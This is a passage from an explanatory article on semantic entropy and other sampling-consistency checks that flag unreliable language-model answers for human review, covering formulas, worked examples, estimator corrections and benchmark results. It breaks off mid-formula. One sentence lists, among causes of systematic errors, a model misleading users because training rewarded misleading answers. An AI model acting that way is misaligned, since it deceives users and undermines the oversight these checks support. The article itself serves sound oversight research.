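# Semantic entropy and sampling consistency as flags for human review of AI answers

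## What does disagreement between a model's answers reveal?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when someone asks it the same question several times. A high value means the answers disagree, so either some of them are wrong or the question has no single answer. It is one of several checks on sampling consistency, the degree to which a model's repeated answers agree. An organization can use such a check to decide which answers a person should review before anyone relies on them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the measure widely known with their *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in which they tested it on trivia, biology, arithmetic and questions typed into Google.

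### Why one question gets several answers

A language model produces text one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one, or draws it at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token affects the probabilities for the next, so one unlikely draw early in an answer can change everything after it. A starting number called the random seed determines the draws, so the same model can give a different answer to the same question when the seed changes.

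Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. At temperature 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, which gives 94 and 6 percent. At temperature 2, it takes their square roots before rescaling, which gives 67 and 33 percent. At temperatures close to zero, the model picks the more likely token almost every time.

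Lowering the temperature makes answers repeat, but it doesn't give the model any more information. It hides the uncertainty that the 20 percent on the second token indicated. Farquhar and colleagues therefore drew ten answers at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied, and one at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, which they graded as right or wrong.

Models have improved, but their answers still vary in this way. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test that repeats easy questions (grade-school arithmetic, simple logic, basic reading) and gives credit only when a model is right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit on just over 92 percent of the question families. When one correct try was enough, the top twelve models all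 scored between 99.3 and 100 percent. Most of the best model's failures were therefore on questions it answered correctly on some tries. A person who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer they got is one of the correct ones.

### Confabulation

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" several times with identical instructions. It sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different mutation. Both answers are fluent and specific, and they look equally good to a reader without the relevant training.

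The wrong answer in this example is a confabulation, meaning that it is also arbitrary and changes with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a companion blog post from the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), where the work was done, gives a simple test, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes. A user who asked once and got the right answer, G12C, would have been partly lucky. A high score is therefore best read as a warning about putting that question to that model, whichever answer it gives.

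Every check in this family assumes that a model tends to repeat an answer when it puts nearly all of its probability on it, and tends to vary its answers when it is guessing. This is plausible because a model with no good basis for choosing between several candidates will often spread its probability over them, but the sampling procedure doesn't guarantee it. Experiments are needed to show whether the assumption holds often enough to be useful.

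A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the repetition makes the error look like knowledge. Sebastian Farquhar warned in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

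Such errors can have several causes, all of which Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation. A model may have learned a falsehood from its training data, such as a misconception repeated on many web pages. It may reason badly in a systematic way, or apply a habit from training where it doesn't work. Or it may mislead the user because training rewarded misleading answers. People often call all of these errors "hallucinations", along with confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues argue in *Nature* that the broad term is unhelpful because it groups failures with different causes. A reviewer can expose a confabulation by asking again, but a learned falsehood will probably just reappear.

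Both sorts of trouble turn up in ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes reliable answers to many of the questions and clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases. It also describes recurring faults, such as outdated information presented as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom given as if they applied everywhere. A check for disagreement would have a fair chance with the first group and a poor one with the second. (Asking on different days is a looser test than resampling, because a company can change its chatbot between Sunday and Monday.)

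Disagreement can also be a harmless difference in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a measure based on wording would count the difference as uncertainty. Semantic entropy is called "semantic" because it avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring disagreement.

### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

Entropy is a standard quantity from information theory for how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

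H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it is largest when all the answers are equally likely.

Suppose ten samples for the sotorasib question split evenly, five for G12C and five for G12D. Each answer has probability 0.5, so the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or 0.69. With a split of nine to one, the entropy falls to 0.33, and with ten identical answers it is 0. If all ten answers were different, it would be ln 10, about 2.30.

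The entropy formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct. If the correct answer is G12C, nine samples of G12C and one of G12D give an entropy of 0.33, but so do nine of G12D and one of G12C, where the most common answer is wrong. Ten samples of G12D give an entropy of zero, even though all ten are wrong. Entropy measures how consistent the model's answers are, and any link between that consistency and correctness depends on the inference above.

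### How to grade a score that predicts errors

Researchers test an uncertainty score on questions with known answers to measure how well it separates the model's wrong answers from its correct ones. Three figures are common in this literature, and one invented example can illustrate all three. A model answers five questions, and for each one researchers also draw ten samples and compute the entropy. The rows run from the most uncertain answer to the least.

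| Question | Split of the ten samples | Entropy | Model's answer | Accuracy on this row and the rows below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 5 | 0.69 | wrong | 60% (3 of 5) |
| B | 8 to 2 | 0.50 | correct | 75% (3 of 4) |
| C | 9 to 1 | 0.33 | wrong | 67% (2 of 3) |
| D | 10 to 0 | 0 | correct | 100% (2 of 2) |
| E | 10 to 0 | 0 | correct | 100% (1 of 1) |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The table has two wrong answers, A and C, and three correct ones, B, D and E, which makes six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. A scores higher than all three correct answers. C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect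 ranking would get 1.

Rejection accuracy is the model's accuracy on the answers left after removing the most uncertain ones. It is 60 percent with every answer included, and 75 percent after removing question A, which leaves 80 percent of the answers. Removing B as well lowers it slightly, because B was correct. AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, summarizes rejection accuracy across all the cut-offs. With only five answers, it is roughly the average of the last column, 0.80.

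AURAC is harder to interpret than AUROC because it depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. In this example, a score that removed answers at random would leave accuracy at about 60 percent at every cut-off, giving an AURAC of about 0.60. A perfect score would have put A and C at the top, but the AURAC would still be only 0.87 because the errors count until they are removed. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, random removal would give an AURAC of about 0.95.

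Adding a sixth question, F, to which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, lowers the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.67. F has an entropy of 0, so it scores below B and ties with D and E, and each tie counts as half. Setting aside every answer with an entropy above zero now leaves D, E and F, with an accuracy of 67 percent, and no stricter threshold on the same score can separate F from the other two. A single repeated error has this large an effect in a small table, and what follows depends heavily on how common such errors are in real models.

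### Why a flag is useful

A flag sends an answer to a person for review when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. Flags are useful when there are too few people to check every answer. If an office receives 1,000 answers a day from a model, 100 of them wrong, and staff have time to check 200, they will find about 20 of the errors by choosing at random. Using a score with an AUROC of 0.5 would be no better. A score that tends to rank wrong answers near the top of the list lets them find more errors in the same time, even if it is far from perfect.

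Sampling is an attractive way to flag answers for review because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. It compares the model's answers with one another, so it works on new questions, including those the reviewer could not answer. Farquhar and colleagues connect this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when people cannot check all of their work. They claim progress on one part of that problem, detecting confabulations that people would otherwise find plausible. When the score is high, the system can send the answer to a human reviewer, decline to answer, warn the user, or look the matter up in a trusted source and try again.

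A model could make much of this unnecessary by declining questions it cannot answer, but leading models often guess instead. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this habit as a "hallucination rate." GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 percent in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though only one other model answered more of the questions correctly.

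Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59 percent therefore does not mean that 59 percent of the model's answers were wrong. For example, on an earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that another leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 67.2 percent of the questions right and had a rate of 72.6 percent on the rest, so it answered about 24 percent of all the questions wrong. The questions were chosen to be hard.

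The habit also varies widely between models. The lowest rate on the benchmark's page is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. So when an office changes its model, far fewer or far more wrong guesses may reach its staff.

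None of these rates show how many of the wrong answers a reviewer could catch by asking the same question again. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers each of the 3,000 questions only once, so the results don't distinguish wrong answers the model would repeat from those it would change on a second try.

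## How is semantic entropy calculated?

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy a year before the *Nature* paper. The method samples several answers to a question, clusters those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the clusters rather than of the wordings.

Their own example shows the effect of the grouping. When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of

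−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94

"Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

Both figures are in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge, and both calculations would have given 0.94. Merging answers either lowers the entropy or leaves it the same.

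This example starts from a complete list of answers, with their probabilities and meanings. Nobody has such a list for a real model, because there are too many ways to word an answer. The practical method estimates the probabilities from a handful of samples and uses another model to judge the meanings.

### Sampling the answers

The software sends the model the same question M times and records each answer with the probability of every token in it. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" and took all ten samples from one model, changing only the random seed. At each step they excluded very unlikely tokens using top-K sampling, which kept only the 50 most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. They report that the method isn't particularly sensitive to such details.

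Temperature can matter more. Kuhn and colleagues, who used an older family of models called OPT, got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures made the answers more accurate but less varied, and higher temperatures did the opposite. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage the questions were about, and the automatic grouping was right only 61 percent of the time, compared with more than 92 percent at lower temperatures. The *Nature* study used newer models at temperature 1, so 0.5 is probably not the best choice for every model.

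### Grouping the answers by meaning

The grouping depends on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do.

The implication must hold in both directions. Suppose the question is where Pablo Picasso was born, and the samples include "Málaga", "Barcelona" and "Spain". Being born in Málaga implies being born in Spain, but not the reverse. With a one-way test, "Spain" would match both "Málaga" and "Barcelona", which contradict each other. The two-way test keeps all three separate.

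The software gives the judge the question along with the two answers, because a short answer may not be a statement on its own. For example, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

The clustering algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues is a short loop:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster, checking entailment in both directions.
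3. If the two answers entail each other, add the new answer to that cluster.
4. If it matches no cluster, start a new one with it.
5. Continue until every answer has a cluster.

Suppose the samples arrive in the order "Paris", "It's Paris", "London", "France's capital is Paris". The first answer starts a cluster and the second joins it. "London" doesn't match "Paris", so it starts another. The fourth answer matches "Paris", so it joins the first cluster without being compared with "It's Paris". This kind of algorithm is called "greedy" because it places each answer once and never moves it.

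If sameness of meaning is transitive, a new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each cluster. Transitivity means that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. An answer that matches one member of a cluster would then match all the others. This reduces the number of comparisons, especially when most answers agree.

The order of the answers can change the clusters, because a judge's verdicts may not be transitive even though sameness of meaning is. Suppose a lenient judge accepts "Spain" as equivalent to both "Málaga" and "Barcelona", but correctly judges that "Málaga" and "Barcelona" differ in meaning. With one sample of each, if "Spain" comes first, the other two answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "Málaga" comes first, "Spain" joins it but "Barcelona" starts its own cluster, and the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues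 acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order, but they didn't find this to be a noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs, where the matches usually looked clear-cut.

### Who judges whether two answers match?

One option is a small model trained only to detect entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a language model further trained on MNLI, a collection of human-labelled sentence pairs. It classifies the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software runs it once in each direction and counts a match only if both results are entailment. To check the model's accuracy, the researchers labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets. The model's results matched their labels about 93 percent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95 percent on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

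The other option is to ask a general-purpose model. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The model had to reply with one of the same three labels. They chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

The language model that compares the answers doesn't have to be able to answer the question itself. It can recognize that "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" are different targets even if it can't identify which one sotorasib binds to. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that comparing meanings was generally much easier for models than answering the original question. They still recommend checking real examples before using the method in production.

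Small entailment judges remain in use. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) used ten samples and a DeBERTa judge, much like the 2023 paper. However, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi found in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) that these judges often separate a short answer from a wordy one with the same meaning. The method in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) doesn't use entailment. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. It then adds up probabilities and calculates the entropy as before.

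### From clusters to a score

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For an answer s with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, given the question x, this is

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

The probability of a meaning cluster c is the sum over all the answers in it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), for every s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

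SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over all clusters c

In theory, the sums cover every answer the model could give, but in practice they cover only the sampled answers, whose probabilities need not add up to 1. The software therefore divides each cluster's total by the total for all clusters, so that the results form a probability distribution. The *Nature* paper's standard estimator includes this step, which is called normalization.

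The probabilities still partly depend on wording. The probability of "It's Paris" includes the model's chance of starting with "It's", a word that doesn't change the answer's meaning. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a cluster removes part of this effect, but Kuhn and colleagues concede that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to unimportant words.

#### Length normalization

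Long answers cause a related problem because an answer's probability tends to fall as it gets longer, even when each token is equally probable. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.51 and a twelve-token answer 0.07.

Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up. For an answer of N tokens, it replaces ln P(s | x) with

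(1/N) × [ln P(s₁ | x) + ln P(s₂ | s₁, x) + …]

With length normalization, both answers in the example get a value of 0.8. If they are the only two samples and have different meanings, normalization changes the shares of their clusters from 88 and 12 percent to 50 percent each, which raises the entropy from 0.36 to 0.69.

It's hard to say which figure is better. Farquhar and colleagues used length normalization because it worked in earlier research and in their own preliminary experiments, but they acknowledge that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature." Using it amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn and colleagues argue that this assumption is sometimes roughly true but can fail when the correct answer is a word or two and a longer answer is itself a sign of uncertainty. In their experiments, length normalization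 had a large effect on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where they are short.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) compared the standard estimator with and without length normalization on three models and four question sets, and found it difficult to conclude which version was better.

### The discrete version

Some companies let customers see a model's answers but not its token probabilities. GPT-4 had this restriction when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, although OpenAI later lifted it. For such cases they proposed discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the share of samples in each cluster. If nᵢ of the M samples fall in cluster i, then

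P(Cᵢ | x) ≈ nᵢ / M

Suppose that, of ten answers about the target of sotorasib, six say KRAS G12C, three say KRAS G12D and one names another protein. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

For comparison, ten matching answers would give 0 and ten different ones 2.30.

The standard estimator usually gives a somewhat different figure for the same ten answers. Suppose the length-normalized probability is 0.8 for each G12C answer, 0.6 for each G12D answer and 0.4 for the last one. The cluster totals are then 4.8, 1.8 and 0.4. Because these add up to 7 rather than 1, the estimator divides each by 7 to turn them into probabilities, which gives shares of 69, 26 and 6 percent and an entropy of 0.77. This is lower than the 0.90 found by counting answers because G12C is both the most common answer and the one with the highest probability each time.

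The discrete version is simpler and avoids the question of length normalization. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the standard version. Counting the clusters would be simpler still, and the count carries some information. Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.9 clusters for TriviaQA questions their model got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. But a count of two could mean that the answers split nine to one or evenly.

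#### Meanings that never turn up

Ten samples can easily miss an uncommon answer. If a model gives an answer 10 percent of the time, the chance that it never appears in ten samples is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent. If the model gives one other answer the rest of the time, the true entropy is 0.33, but the discrete score is 0 whenever the rarer answer doesn't appear.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared discrete scores from small samples with standard scores from 100 samples, which they treated as the true values. The discrete scores were too low on average at the sample sizes people normally use. The errors were especially large on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have several acceptable answers.

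Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, because a short survey will miss some of the rare ones. One of their methods uses the number of species seen only once to estimate how much the survey missed. In the sotorasib example, one sample in ten is alone in its cluster, so the method estimates that the observed meanings cover 90 percent of the answers the model would generate. It then multiplies each cluster's share by 0.9 and gives more weight to the rare clusters, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06.

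McCabe and colleagues refined this correction. On BioASQ, their version reduced the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0, depending on the model, to 0.7–0.8. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so some bias will remain whatever the method. The ecologists' correction does nothing when all ten samples agree, because no answer is then alone in its cluster. The estimated coverage is therefore 100 percent, and the score stays at 0.

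If an office only ranks questions from most to least uncertain, scores that are all somewhat too low may barely change the order. They are more likely to cause problems if the office uses a fixed threshold, because a threshold chosen with ten samples per question may not suit scores computed from five.

### Why the formula changed in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 papers define semantic entropy in the same way, but they estimate it differently. For k clusters, the 2023 formula was

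−(1/k) × [ln P(C₁ | x) + … + ln P(Cₖ | x)]

This is a plain average that gives every cluster the same weight, regardless of its probability. The 2024 formula weights each logarithm by the cluster's probability, as the definition of entropy requires.

The Paris example shows how much this matters. With cluster probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 formula gives −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or 1.20, when the true entropy is 0.33. Two clusters can't have an entropy above 0.69, so 1.20 isn't even a possible value. Worse, an even split between "Paris" and "London" gets 0.69 from the same formula. The old estimator therefore rates a model that nearly always says "Paris" as more uncertain than one that is split down the middle. (Kuhn and colleagues' own worked example gives 0.33 because they calculated it from the definition.)

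Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, explained the mistake. The 2023 formula averaged the logarithms over the list of distinct clusters, where "Paris" and "London" each appear once. A plain average of logarithms estimates entropy correctly if likely clusters enter the average more often than unlikely ones. For example, averaging over ten samples, nine in the "Paris" cluster and one in the "London" cluster, would give 0.33.

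The correction's practical effect varied widely. Aichberger and colleagues ran both formulas on OPT models with the same sampling method. For the largest model, the corrected formula raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.82 to 0.83. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC rose from 0.44, which is worse than chance, to 0.86.

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues justify the change more pragmatically, saying that the new formula gave much better results. They add that the two formulas should have the same expected value, which is true of an average over samples but not of the average over clusters in the 2023 paper. They also fixed token-handling bugs in their code that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

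The old formula is still available in LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty measures. Its documentation page, *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module*, calls the 2023 estimator "mean" and the corrected one "direct". Two published results for "semantic entropy" may therefore come from different formulas, and anyone comparing them should check which one each used.

### The score belongs to the question

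The x in SE(x) is the question, so every answer to that question has the same score. In the sotorasib example, that score is 0.90 whether someone received the majority answer, G12C, or the protein that only one sample named.

The answer a user sees may not be one of the samples used to calculate entropy. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, graded a low-temperature answer that they left out of the calculation. Such an answer will often belong to the largest cluster, but it could belong to a small one or match none of them.

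A reviewer who sees only a semantic entropy of 0.90 knows that the question deserves a check, but not what to look for. It is more helpful to show the reviewer the clusters, such as six samples for G12C, three for G12D and one for another protein, because they identify which claims to look up. The software already produces these clusters to calculate the score.

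## How do other consistency checks compare sampled answers?

A semantic entropy score applies to a whole question, so it doesn't show which part of an answer to doubt. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of an answer by comparing it with further answers from the same model to the same question. Both methods rest on the assumption that made-up facts tend to vary from one answer to the next. SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of the answers, not their token probabilities.

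### Scoring an answer sentence by sentence

The software starts with the answer under review and draws more samples to compare it with. Manakul and colleagues generated the answer itself at temperature 0 and then drew 20 samples at temperature 1. They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples:

- BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are, using a language model's numerical representations of their words. The software finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these best matches and subtracts the average from 1.
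- In the question-answering version, one model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another model answers them from the original text and then from each sample. The score rises when the answers differ.
- An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The software counts how often each one occurs in the samples and the answer together. The best variant looked at single tokens and scored a sentence by its rarest one, so a name or date that appears nowhere else gives a high score.
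- In the entailment version, a small judge model estimates whether each sample contradicts the sentence.
- In the prompt version, a general-purpose model says whether each sample supports the sentence.

The entailment score for a sentence r and samples S₁ to S_N is an average:

score(r) = (1/N) × [P(contradiction | r, S₁) + … + P(contradiction | r, S_N)]

The formula leaves out the judge's third label, neutral, so P(contradiction) is the judge's probability for contradiction divided by the sum of its probabilities for contradiction and entailment.

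For the prompt version, the general-purpose model reads one sample and the sentence, and answers the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With x₁ to x_N for these values, the score is

score(r) = (1/N) × (x₁ + … + x_N)

Suppose an answer about Maria Keller, an invented chemist, contains the sentence "Keller was born in Vienna", and the software draws four samples.

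| Sample | Birthplace in the sample | Prompt version | Entailment version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vienna | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Graz | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Vienna | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The two versions differ mainly on sample 4, which doesn't mention a birthplace. The prompt version counts it as heavily as the sample that says Graz, because neither supports the sentence. In the entailment version, the judge might assign 90 percent to neutral, 6 percent to entailment and 4 percent to contradiction. The value is then 0.04/(0.06 + 0.04), or 0.40, which depends only on the 10 percent not assigned to neutral.

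### The original test

No standard test set existed in 2023, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They judged 516 accurate, 631 partly wrong and 761 entirely wrong. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 when the two wrong labels were combined.

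The researchers graded each check by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the check flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores get an area equal to the share of false sentences, which was 73 percent here. The researchers also used this measure to test how well low scores picked out accurate sentences.

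| Check | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Rarest token | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Best score from GPT-3's token probabilities | 87.5 | 54.0 |
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |

The prompt and entailment versions beat GPT-3's own token probabilities in both columns. But 93.4 is less impressive given that a check that flagged every sentence would be right 73 percent of the time. Few people would use a model that gets three sentences in four wrong, and a check's flags are less reliable when fewer sentences are false. For example, if a check flags 80 percent of false sentences and 20 percent of accurate ones, 92 percent of its flags are correct when 73 percent of the sentences are false, but only 17 percent are correct when 5 percent are false.

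Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test. They left out the passages that GPT-3 had made up completely and looked for entirely wrong sentences in the rest. The prompt version scored 53.2, the entailment version 45.2 and the best token-probability measure 38.9, compared with 29.7 for chance. The prompt version still had a clear lead, but it was much less reliable than in the easier test.

Its results also depend on which model does the comparison. Weaker models couldn't do it at all. When GPT-3 and ChatGPT each judged the same 7,632 pairs of a sentence and a sample, they agreed on 82 percent.

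### Counting votes

Answers are much easier to compare when each one ends in a number or a multiple-choice letter. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this to improve a model's answers. Their method, self-consistency voting, prompts the model to write out its reasoning, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer.

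In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model chose the most likely token at every step, it answered 40 because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Voting picks the most common answer among the samples, on the assumption that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

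The vote also produces a confidence score. If n samples give final answers a₁ to a_n, and a* is the most common, the vote share is

share = (number of samples with the answer a*) / n

Wang and colleagues found that the share of sampled answers matching the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using a low share as a sign that the model doesn't know. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the share also tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and question set. It warns that the share is not a probability of being correct. An answer with 80 percent of the vote can be right much more or much less often than 80 percent of the time.

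Several researchers have tried to improve majority voting by giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. Wang and colleagues weighted each solution by its length-normalized probability and got 74.1 percent on GSM8K, about the same as the plain vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and found that none beat plain majority voting after correcting for the number of comparisons.

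Voting lowers accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, one wrong answer 45 percent of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single sample would be right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over hundreds of samples would almost never be right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66 percent for Llama-3-8B.

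### When vote share and entropy disagree

Unlike vote share, which depends only on the most common answer, entropy depends on all the answers. The table compares the two for three ways of splitting ten samples. The last column shows a third score, from *CaliDist* (2026), which divides the entropy by its largest possible value for that number of distinct answers and subtracts the result from 1.

| Split of ten samples | Vote share | Entropy | Confidence from normalized entropy |
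|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 6/1/1/1/1 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
| 5/5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

The first two splits have the same vote share, but the second has almost twice the entropy. An office that reviews the cases with the highest entropy first will start with 6/1/1/1/1, while one that reviews the lowest vote share first will start with 5/5. Normalizing the entropy moves 6/1/1/1/1 from the least confident of the three cases to the most confident.

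The best order isn't obvious. In the 6/4 case, another ten samples could easily put the second answer ahead. In the 6/1/1/1/1 case, no other answer is close, which is a reason to trust the leading one, but the four other answers suggest that the model was partly guessing. Vote share is more suitable if the user will receive the leading answer, while entropy is more suitable for deciding whether the model should answer at all. The normalized score seems hard to justify for either purpose because it gives the model credit for producing more distinct answers.

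### Degrees of similarity

Voting and meaning clustering both treat two answers as either the same or different. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, argued that this is too rigid. For example, if asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, and computed the uncertainty from all the pairwise similarities.

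One way to measure the similarity of two answers is to average the probabilities that each entails the other. In the example of Picasso's birthplace, an ideal judge would assign a probability of 1 that "Málaga" entails "Spain" and 0 that "Spain" entails "Málaga", so their similarity is 0.5. Neither "Málaga" nor "Barcelona" entails the other, so their similarity is 0.

| | Málaga | Spain | Barcelona | Row total |
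|---|---|---|---|---|
| Málaga | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Spain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Barcelona | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The simplest score is the average distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity. The nine similarities add up to 5, so the average distance is (9 − 5)/9, or 0.44. Lin and colleagues call this the degree score, because in graph theory a row total is the "degree" of a point in a network.

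Another score estimates the number of meanings without forming clusters. It divides each similarity in the matrix by the square root of the product of the two answers' row totals, then adds up the positive eigenvalues of the new matrix (eigenvalues are numbers that summarize a matrix's structure). None of the eigenvalues is negative here, so their sum equals the sum of the diagonal, 1/1.5 + 1/2 + 1/1.5, or about 1.83. The three answers therefore count as slightly fewer than two meanings. If all similarities are 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups, the score equals the number of clusters. A third score, eccentricity, uses the same matrix to place the answers in space and measures how far they lie from their center.

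Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, kept the idea of entropy but applied it to a similarity matrix. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and compute

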